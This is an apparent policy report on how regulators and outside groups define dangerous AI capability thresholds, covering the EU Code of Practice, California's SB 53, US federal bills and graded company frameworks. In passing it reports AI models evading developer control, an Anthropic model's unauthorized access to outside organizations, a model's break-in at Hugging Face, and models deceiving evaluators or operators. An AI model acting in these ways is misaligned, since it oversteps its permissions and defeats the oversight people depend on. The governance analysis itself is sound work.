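Delay is a more serious problem. The comment period for NIST's uplift draft lasts 90 days, longer than Anthropic took to release three major models in the fall of 2026. The European Commission requested AI standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The committee missed it, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules that depend on the standards. A numerical capability threshold developed this slowly could be obsolete by the time it is published. Guidance on methods stays useful longer, because advice to report the number of attempts or describe the comparison group applies equally to next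 year's model.

The voting rules also make it hard to agree on anything contentious. An ISO draft needs the support of two-thirds of the participating countries that vote, and it fails if more than a quarter of all votes are against. With 30 countries voting, nine could block a draft that the other 21 supported. The usual solution is wording vague enough for everyone to accept, and ISO's definition of risk, "effect of uncertainty on objectives", seems to be an example.

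Standards committees favour organisations that can afford to take part, because the work takes years and most participants' employers pay for their time. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half the members of the European committee on AI worked for companies or consultancies. The prominence of companies is partly deliberate in the United States, where a report published by NIST in 2026 describes the country's approach to standards as "private sector-led". Companies have most of the technical knowledge, and a method written without them might not work. But they also have an interest in how demanding the method is, and the groups most likely to want a stricter one have the fewest people to send to committees.

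Even a good standard would not settle who runs the test. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that claims about AI safety rely entirely on evaluations by companies or by vendors they choose, and proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. "Entirely" is an overstatement, because CAISI and the UK institute also evaluate models. But as long as CAISI does not publish most of its results on American models, the public is little better off than if companies and their chosen vendors ran every evaluation.

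## The EU Code of Practice: a list of risks written by committee and backed by law

The EU addresses dangerous abilities in general-purpose models through a code of practice, which the European Commission published on July 10, 2025. The technical standards that Europe is now writing do not cover these abilities. The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, which OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not track. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act binds developers whether they sign or not, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine those that break it. Each company still decides how much risk is acceptable, unless the Commission objects.

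### What counts as a systemic risk

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces the term's three-part definition. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of such models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on the models.

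High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The definition therefore compares a model with other models instead of with a fixed level of danger. If every leading model became twice as good at hacking, roughly the same models as before would have high-impact capabilities.

The Act presumes that any model above its compute threshold has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on criteria such as its number of users and the tools it can access, according to *CHAPTER V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the relevant articles. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider.

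Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Code sets out how to do this, because the Act does not say in detail. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists four risks that signatories must always assess. Of the three leading developers, only Google DeepMind covers all four.

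| Risk | What the Code covers | Gaps in the developers' main frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Help with attacks or accidents involving these weapons or materials | Anthropic and OpenAI have no nuclear or radiological threshold |
| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, change or shut down a model | OpenAI tracks only self-improvement |
| Cyber offense | Help with large, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure | Anthropic has no threshold |
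| Harmful manipulation | Distorting the beliefs or behavior of large populations or powerful decision-makers | Anthropic and OpenAI have no threshold |

For both CBRN and cyber offense, the Code covers models that make an attack easier to attempt, which mainly concerns novices, and models that make it more harmful, which mainly concerns experts. A signatory therefore cannot ignore the help a model gives experts.

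### Who wrote the Code

The Commission's AI Office chose 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, and nine of them wrote the safety and security chapter. They included Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's most cited AI researchers, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) says that the AI Office selected them partly because they had no financial interests in the outcome.

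Hundreds of people from companies, universities and civil society took part. The first consultation drew 427 submissions, and the first two drafts drew 354 and 336 more. The chairs also held workshops for developers and met representatives of national governments and the European Parliament.

The chairs only had to listen to objections, whereas a standards committee has to find wording that almost nobody votes against. They could therefore keep a contested item such as manipulation on the list or take another off. But a few unelected experts were then deciding how to interpret a law that Parliament and the member states had negotiated, and this became one of the main complaints about the third draft.

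### The fight over fundamental rights

An earlier draft required developers to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. The third draft, published in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks that developers could choose whether to assess. That list also included child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent, and threats to privacy and free expression, according to Tech Policy Press.

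The drafters gave two reasons. They read the Act's definition as covering only risks that arise from the special abilities of the most advanced models. They also thought the optional risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", such as the EU's rules on data protection and online platforms.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, answered both points in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). It noted that the Act's definition names fundamental rights and that the Act's preamble mentions discrimination and privacy. CDT argued that an advanced model can make an old problem much worse because so many products depend on the model. It also cited research in which larger models understood African American English better than smaller ones but were more prejudiced against it.

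CDT pointed out that most of the Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to finished AI systems, not the models inside them. A company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model may be unable to remove the model's biases. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and many model developers do not run a service that large.

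Fortune (2025) reported that EU lawmakers had also objected, writing to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, that the draft would weaken the Act in "dangerous, undemocratic" ways. They worried that the Commission wanted to please the Trump administration, at a time when American developers were lobbying hard against parts of the Act. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter to Virkkunen, focused on fundamental rights and the protection of children.

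Some developers disliked the required list for the opposite reason. Hugging Face had opposed it since the first draft. Its *EU AI Act* argued that the required risks would shut smaller companies and researchers out of AI development, and that the Code should focus on more immediate concerns instead of trying to predict technology years ahead.

The drafters had a reasonable case that discrimination did not fit the definition, since an employer can discriminate with a fairly weak model. But they kept manipulation on the required list without applying the same test, although experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that a small model can be very persuasive. Manipulation, like discrimination, may therefore not be specific to the most advanced models.

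The argument about other laws has since weakened. The Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, were due to apply from August 2, 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese outlet Yicai, reports that an amending law known as the AI Omnibus has postponed them to December 2, 2027. For high-risk AI inside regulated products, the new date is August 2, 2028. The Omnibus did fill one gap the joint letter had complained about. Since December 2, 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent.

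The final Code is a compromise. It does not restore discrimination to the required list, but signatories must consider fundamental rights when they look for further risks. Two members of Parliament who followed the drafting, Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara, called it a "first level of protection" (quoted in Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*). WITNESS, a human-rights group, found it more balanced than the drafts but thought it still put the private sector's interests first.

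As a result of the compromise, a signatory may have to report discrimination that it never had to test for. The Code requires signatories to report a serious incident within 15 days if their model contributed to a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

### From identifying risks to reporting them

A signatory first writes a safety framework. For each risk, it sets "tiers", levels defined mainly by what a model can do, and describes the safeguards it would need at each. It also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy of the framework.

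Before releasing a model, the developer lists the risks it could pose, including the four required ones. To find others, the developer considers harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples range from discrimination to the concentration of power. The developer can then drop any of these additional risks that do not fit the Act's definition of systemic risk. A company could still drop discrimination, for example, by deciding that it is not specific to its most advanced models.

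For each remaining risk, the developer works out how the harm could happen and tests the model. Its testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it. The Code suggests most evaluations need at least 20 business days. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the developer cannot find qualified ones or the model is about as safe as an earlier "safe reference model".

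That second exception could let small gains accumulate. The new model must not score meaningfully higher than the reference model on relevant tests, but the developer can disregard minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. If each exempt model became the reference for the next, ten gains of 2% would compound to about 22%. The Code does not clearly rule this out, although a developer cannot use the exception if it has other reasons to think the risk has materially increased.

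The developer next estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, either in numbers or in words such as "moderate". It then compares the result with its tiers, adds a safety margin and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the developer must add safeguards or restrict the model and then repeat the assessment.

Finally, the developer sends the AI Office a Model Report with its reasons for going ahead, relevant test results and at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but the AI Office can extend the deadline by up to 15 business days if the developer acts in good faith and sends an interim version. The Code therefore doesn't require approval before release. The public sees only summaries, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

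### What the Code fixes and what it leaves open

The Code sets the minimum list of harms and much of the procedure, but it leaves the company most of the other choices involved in defining a threshold.

| Choice | Fixed by the Act or the Code | Left to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Four required risks and five broad areas to search | Whether any further risk is systemic |
| User | Tests must match the skill of likely attackers | Which attackers to consider |
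| Baseline | None for the four required risks | What the model's help is compared with |
| Severity | A "significant impact" on the EU market | Where each tier begins |
| Standard of proof | A safety margin, and a general principle of precaution | The size of the margin |
| Who decides | The company first, subject to the Commission's powers | Who inside the company decides |

Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks. One signatory sets its tiers at 50% and 80%, and another at 75% and 90%. The first must apply the safeguards for its lower tier, while the second does not have to. Both companies have followed the Code's instructions for the form of a tier, because their tiers are measurable and include at least one the model has not reached. The second company would have to justify its higher numbers to the AI Office, but the Code contains no number to compare them with.

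According to CDT, the third draft required developers to identify a tier of unacceptable risk for each required hazard. Under the final text, they need only include a tier that the model has not reached and explain how they use their tiers to decide what is acceptable.

In its rules on protecting a model from theft, the Code describes the outside attackers that a company must be able to resist as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. It does not describe in similar detail the people who might misuse a model. Such a description would have helped settle whether a threshold should concern undergraduates or well-funded teams.

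### Who signed

Most leading Western developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, signed the whole Code in the summer of 2025. xAI called the copyright rules an overreach and signed only the chapter on safety and security, which meant accepting all four required risks. Meta refused to sign any of the Code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025.

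Developers that refuse to sign the Code, as Meta did, must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that they assess and reduce systemic risks. They may propose a different list of risks but must persuade the AI Office that it is adequate. Signing makes it easier to show compliance, although under the Code's terms, following it is not conclusive evidence.

### Who can overrule a company

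The Commission, acting through the AI Office, can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model and order the developer to fix, restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

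A scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a formal alert about a model that seems dangerous, but it cannot give orders to companies. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. A developer in Europe therefore has a clear route of appeal, which the executive order on the US National Security Agency's secret threshold does not provide.

On paper, these powers let the Commission override a company's threshold. It would have to show that the company had failed to meet its duties under the Act, for instance by setting its tiers too high to keep the risk acceptable. No court appears to have considered what would count as too high. The Commission also needs technical staff who can argue with the developers, and the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday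 with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on August 2, 2026. The Omnibus did not delay enforcement. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. She did not name the companies. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission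 also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

In October, Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about two incidents from the summer: the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model's unauthorized access to three outside organizations. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Euronews also reported that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

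Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Many of its duties apply only if a company places a model on the EU market, and the model that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased. The Act's preamble exempts models used purely inside a company, unless that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that keeping a model in-house puts it outside the Act's scope. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, thinks that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in but that developers may not have to report future incidents.

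By early December, the Commission did not appear to have fined a developer under these rules or ordered one to withdraw a model. The questions Virkkunen described were about security, access and monitoring. She did not mention asking any company to justify where it had set its tiers.

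## Laws that define catastrophe by deaths and dollars, and bills for a government hazard scale

The EU Code of Practice names four risks but sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage for a disaster. California, New York and Illinois define catastrophe by deaths and dollar damage, but they leave developers to work out which abilities could cause one. Several members of Congress want the federal government to identify those abilities instead. One proposal would have agencies sort models into official hazard levels, much as the Energy Department sorts nuclear sites. None of the federal proposals had become law by early December 2026.

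### More than 50 people or $1 billion

California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that one of the most advanced models will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

- gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
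- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

New York's legislature originally set the RAISE Act's threshold at 100 people, but amendments aligned the law with California's definition. Illinois's SB 315 appears to use the same figures and causes.

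SB 53 excludes lawful activity by the federal government and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. It also excludes information that people can find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. This last exclusion sets a fairly strict baseline. Anthropic defended Fable 5 by arguing that other public models could find the same software flaws, but a competitor's model would not count as an alternative source under this rule.

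Two federal proposals use California's numbers. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on advanced AI, includes them and adds cyber weapons to the CBRN list (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

The second is a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damages. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. The bill does not list chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

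California uses these numbers to determine which risks a company must plan for and write about, which is a small burden even if the risk is remote. Anthropic's draft uses the same numbers to determine when the government may intervene, and the word "imminent" makes intervention much harder. A model that was helping a group prepare an attack for the following year would pose a material risk, but a judge might not call that risk imminent.

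### Two imagined incidents

Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to attack a payment network and drain $1.5 billion from accounts, without hurting anyone. Gang members choose the targets and approve each step. The loss is large enough for SB 53, but the attack does not fit the law's cyber clause because people supervised the model throughout. It would have fit if the gang had given the model one instruction and left it alone. Even then, if most of the $1.5 billion were lost sales instead of stolen money, a court might decide that it was not damage to property.

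In the second incident, a political group uses a model to talk to millions of voters, feed them false claims and swing a national election. None of the American definitions covers this, because nobody dies and no property is lost.

| Incident | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act (July version) | Anthropic's draft | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gang directs a $1.5 billion cyberattack | No | Probably | Probably, if imminent | Yes |
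| Model carries out the same attack unsupervised | Yes | Yes | Probably, if imminent | Yes |
| Persuasion campaign swings an election | No | No | No | Yes |

Adding deaths would not necessarily change California's result in the last row. If the campaign set off a riot that killed 60 people, it would exceed the casualty threshold but still lack a listed cause, unless the model had escaped its developer's control. SB 53 does cover one kind of persuasion, because its list of crimes includes theft by false pretense. A model that tricked 400,000 people out of $3,000 each without human supervision would take $1.2 billion, but the state would have to argue that 400,000 separate frauds were a single incident.

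### Why an outcome does not tell anyone what to test

The figure of 50 people describes an outcome that no laboratory can measure before a release, so a developer has to translate it into abilities that a test can detect. This translation requires the same chain of estimates as a risk threshold, from the number of attempts to the deaths per success. SB 53 requires large developers to describe the capability thresholds they use for this purpose, but it does not specify a test or a score.

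Two companies can make that translation honestly and still disagree. Suppose both find that their models raise a novice's chance of making a weapon by two percentage points. One assumes that 20 groups a year would try, and expects 0.4 additional successful attacks a year. The other assumes two groups, and expects 0.04 a year, or one every 25 years. The first company would probably call the risk material and the second might not, and the law doesn't specify how many groups to assume.

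A capability definition would specify the middle of this chain. A law could, for example, define a model as dangerous if it completes a particular simulated attack in half of its attempts. Regulators could check that before release, and companies would have less room to choose convenient assumptions. But such a rule would go out of date quickly, and developers could train their models to fail that one test. The casualty figure will still mean the same thing in ten years, and it applies to any method of attack.

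Critics of SB 53 are more concerned that a company can follow the law and still be unsafe. The framework that a developer must follow does not have to keep risk below any particular level. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, calls "mere transparency" insufficient. The group pointed out that companies had already found people using their models for cyberattacks.

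### A hazard scale modeled on nuclear sites and laboratories

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), released in November, proposes that government bodies rather than companies set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and the defense, intelligence and health agencies would jointly set the levels, which would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. They would have six months to publish them. The document names no sponsor, so its political support is hard to judge.

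Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to models and facilities, to check that the safeguards matched the hazard. They would stay out of content moderation and business decisions. Companies supplying AI for high-risk military and intelligence work could face penalties for knowingly hiding serious risks. The list of hazards does not include persuasion.

The framework compares AI hazard levels to two existing systems. The first is the Energy Department's method for nuclear facilities, which depends mainly on how much of each radioactive material a site holds. The department publishes a threshold quantity for each material, so two inspectors with the same inventory should get the same answer. A site with several materials adds up its fractions of the thresholds. For example, a building with 60% of the threshold amount of one material and 50% of another has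 a total of 1.1, which exceeds the limit of 1.

AI capabilities have no common unit like the gram, so adding a 60% score on a hacking test to a 50% score on a biology test gives a meaningless total. A nuclear site's inventory also stays the same until someone moves material, whereas users often find ways to get more out of a model after its release. The nuclear comparison supports the idea that government can define a hazard and attach safeguards to it, but it makes measurement look much easier than it would be for AI.

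Biosafety levels are a closer match. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health describe four levels of laboratory practice and equipment, from ordinary benches for harmless microbes to sealed suites for viruses such as Ebola. Laboratories choose a level by judging how easily a microbe spreads, how severe the disease is, whether a treatment exists and what the work involves. So experts can agree on levels without measuring danger in a single unit. The CDC's guidance is mostly advisory, but funding conditions and separate laws on the most dangerous pathogens give it much of its force.

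The comparison with biosafety levels is weaker for released models. Biosafety levels set rules for keeping a microbe inside a laboratory, while AI companies want millions of people to use their models. The comparison therefore fits theft of a model's weights, or a model breaking out of a test, better than misuse by customers. Experts also have decades of records on laboratory infections, but a new model has no track record at release.

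Anthropic borrowed the same idea in 2023, when it loosely based the "AI Safety Levels" in its first policy on biosafety levels. The labels did not solve the problem of deciding when a model had reached the next level. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raised this problem in a critique of OpenAI's federal proposal, noting that loss of control, self-improvement and even cyber and CBRN capability lack agreed evaluation methods.

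Six months is probably enough time to describe the levels in words but not to agree on tests for them, because standards bodies work slowly. Under the framework, agencies would check the levels against real incidents, which would help with cyberattacks and loss of control. The Hugging Face break-in is an obvious test case, since the scale would need correcting if it rated the model involved as low-hazard. There seems to be no comparable AI-assisted biological attack to check against, so the biological levels would rest on expert judgment.

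Companies now choose the attacker, the baseline and the severity themselves. A government scale could set all three while the tests improve, even if its levels were written only in words.

### Who would define and decide in each proposal

By December 2026, members of Congress had proposed several ways to move these decisions to government. Some would leave the government with little power to stop a release.

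| Proposal | Who defines the danger | Who tests or checks | Who can block a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard-scale framework | NIST, national laboratories and other agencies | Federal examiners inside companies | Not specified | Outline |
| Sen. Warner's bill | A new board within NIST | NSA gets early access | Nobody, once the NSA has had access | Bill text, apparently no vote |
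| Sen. Cantwell's framework | NIST | Government and outside groups | Undecided | Principles, no bill text |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No binding federal safety standards | Outside verifiers | Commerce Department | Revised bill |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in Commerce | Outside verifiers | The regulator, which must approve each release | New Senate bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Department | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary | Discussion draft |

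Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* has the clearest capability definition. Under the bill, an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board would develop technical evaluations to determine "what capabilities or combination of capabilities" pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. The bill covers models that have those capabilities or could be modified to have them, so the board would largely decide which developers the law applies to.

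The board would include members chosen by NIST, the Commerce and Treasury Departments, the NSA and CISA, and outside experts, some of them from AI companies. Members could not vote on matters from which they or their employers would directly and materially benefit. Developers would have to give the NSA a covered model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release, or face fines of at least $100,000 a day. Such access is voluntary under the current executive order. But the NSA could only offer security guidance, so a developer that shared a dangerous model on time could still release it.

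Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wants NIST to write standards for catastrophic risks, including AI agents that escape their testing environments. An aide told Roll Call that national security experts might test whether AI systems help with weapons, while outside groups might test whether agents deceive their operators. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported that enforcement had not been decided. Her six principles matter more than a typical outline because she could chair the committee when Democrats take control of Congress in January.

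The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have a Commerce Department official license outside verifiers and would require the largest developers to hire one, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The verifier would judge whether a company had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The threshold would therefore depend largely on what counts as "acceptable", as it already does in the companies' own frameworks, but the verifier would decide instead of the company.

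In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act as a full licensing system and consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills. Under SAFE, a model would have to meet government safety standards before its developer could use it internally or release it. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, and require human oversight of AI research. The limit on speed would extend the definition of danger to include how quickly models improve, which neither a casualty figure nor a fixed hazard level measures.

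SAFE is also the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah. Its main weakness is that most of its measures, other than emergency powers the Commerce Secretary would get almost at once, would start after 18 months. If the president signed it in January 2027, those delayed measures would apply from July 2028.

Other proposals define danger more loosely or postpone defining it. In September, senators were discussing a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026)). Such a duty needs no list of capabilities, but officials and courts would have to decide what is reasonable. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test models first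 and use the results to design standards and licensing (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). A House "kill switch" bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026)). None of these appears to have reached a final vote.

### The demand for government standards and the objections

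On September 16, 2026, twenty organizations and five individuals wrote to Senate leaders. They asked Congress to "empower the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards, to require independent audits and to let states go further. The signatories of the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), ranged from Consumer Reports and Public Citizen to the conservative Institute for Family Studies, and included Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act.

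The letter's best argument is the companies' record. Americans for Responsible Innovation says separately that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their safety commitments in the past two years. Anthropic, for example, stopped promising to keep risk acceptable regardless of what its competitors do. But the letter does not specify which hazards the standards should cover or where to set the thresholds, and the signatories might disagree about both.

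Cato, a libertarian think tank, is more concerned with the number of different sets of rules. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI Framework*, Londoño (2026) argues that a federal framework could help consumers and industry only if it overrides state laws, because differing state rules are costly and confusing. For now, this argument is stronger for reporting and audit rules than for definitions of catastrophe, since the three state definitions are so similar. Companies could face conflicting requirements if states start setting different capability thresholds.

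Congress has moved away from Cato's position. A bipartisan House draft in June would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). As of December, none of the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals would override stronger state laws.

Anthropic wants binding federal rules, but with much tighter limits on official discretion. Under its draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the judge would not defer to the department or to outside evaluators. Anthropic has some reason to want this, since the same department cut off its models in June without a published test. Under the draft, officials would have had to prove in court that Amazon's bypass created an imminent risk of mass casualties or enormous losses, and the public evidence falls far short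 of showing that.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the draft goes too far in the other direction. It would prevent the department from ever setting standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and state laws such as SB 53 would disappear. Nathan Calvin of Encode noted that the court would have to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it available. That imbalance is hard to defend, even for someone who shares Anthropic's distrust of officials. Anthropic's head of federal affairs later said the company would revise the language on state laws.

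OpenAI is less wary of government testing. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, it supports public institutions that evaluate models before release, and wants to start with safeguards that most people already accept and strengthen them later. The Institute for Security and Technology warned that if Congress overrode state laws first and agencies then took two years to develop tests, developers would spend that time under neither a state definition of catastrophe nor a working federal one.

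## Thresholds proposed and graded by outside groups

Campaign groups, academics and nonprofits can propose their own thresholds, grade the frameworks that companies publish, and argue that the usual lists of hazards leave out harms AI already causes, but they cannot block a model or fine its developer. Since 2025 they have been better at showing how vague the companies' thresholds are than at replacing them, and they disagree among themselves about what a threshold should cover.

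### A call for red lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines began in September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. Its organizers, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, want governments to agree on international limits for AI by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organizations have signed, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. The organizers define a red line as a ban that holds under any circumstances. Most capability thresholds are weaker, because a company can still release a model that crosses one if it adds safeguards.

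The call contains no specific red line. The campaign gives examples on its website but says it "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines", which scientists and diplomats would have to define. This probably helped attract a wide range of signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Anthropic's head of information security and the Chinese developer Z.ai. People can agree that AI must not help anyone build weapons of mass destruction without agreeing on how much help is too much, which is the subject of most disputes over biological thresholds.

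In the six months after the launch, the organizers held six workshops in five countries and reported that the same six subjects came up each time: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattack, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. This is some evidence of agreement on hazard categories, though attendees are likely to share the campaign's concerns. Less than a month before the deadline, governments do not appear to have agreed on any red lines.

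### The Berkeley thresholds

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote specific thresholds in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, which covers eight categories of risk. Five resemble the companies' own categories: CBRN weapons, cyberattack, model autonomy, persuasion and deception. The other three are toxic content, discrimination and socioeconomic disruption.

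The table gives some of the proposed lines from both groups.

| Proposed by | The line | Could a developer test it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Global Call | Persuasive abilities that "demonstrably exceed human expert levels", used to manipulate large populations | The ability, yes; the use, only after release |
| Global Call | Systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization" | Copying, yes, in a closed environment; "significantly" needs a definition |
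| Berkeley, CBRN | A rise of at least 25 percentage points in an attacker's chance of success or in the accuracy of an attack plan | Yes, with a large enough trial |
| Berkeley, deception | A model that can "substantially and persistently" deceive its evaluators | Poorly, since a model that good at deception might pass the test |
| Berkeley, discrimination | Bias beyond accepted industry standards that causes a "substantial disparity in outcomes" | Only for a particular use, such as hiring |
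| Berkeley, jobs | Systems able to displace so many workers that large groups become destitute | No, because the result depends on the economy and on welfare policy |

The 25-point line is precise enough to check against published results. In Anthropic's 2025 trial of written plans for acquiring a biological weapon, Claude Opus 4 raised the average score by 38 points, well over the Berkeley line. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, whose models included Opus 4, found no benefit on its main measure, which would put Opus 4 under the line. Under Berkeley's rule, a model is over the line if it meets any one criterion, so the written-plan result would be enough to put Opus 4 over it and settle a question that Anthropic left open.

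A threshold set as a fixed number of percentage points can also miss large relative increases when success is rare. If a model raised a novice's chance of success from 5% to 20%, the novice would be four times as likely to succeed, but the increase would be only 15 points. Raman and colleagues have a separate rule for tests that compare people with experts. It covers models that take novices at least halfway to expert level, so it would cover this model only if experts succeeded no more than 35% of the time.

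The discrimination threshold has a different problem, because it measures a product more than the model inside it. Raman and colleagues suggest that a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 in two groups' outcomes usually indicates little disparity. If a hiring tool shortlisted 40% of applicants from one group and 28% from another, the ratio would be 0.7, outside that range. With different instructions or applicants, the same model might produce a ratio of 0.95. The threshold also refers to industry standards for fairness, which gives companies some control over a limit meant to constrain them.

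Six months after the Berkeley paper, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) still found it unclear which specific thresholds would be appropriate. Several of the researchers work at the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries that has been studying AI risk thresholds.

### Grading the companies' thresholds

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They work for SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. They scored each framework from 0 to 100% on every criterion, and gave an explanation and suggestions for improvement with each of the 780 scores.

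Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing answer to each criterion would have scored 54%, so standards that no company has met explain only part of the low scores.

The companies scored especially badly on measurable thresholds. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less for quantitative capability thresholds, usually because they relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift". None scored above 10% for a quantitative standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a rule that fewer than 1% of attempts to bypass a filter may succeed. OpenAI had one of the few numerical capability thresholds, which covers AI that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework gave a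 doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of dangerous acceleration, but version 3.0 referred only to "historical rates".

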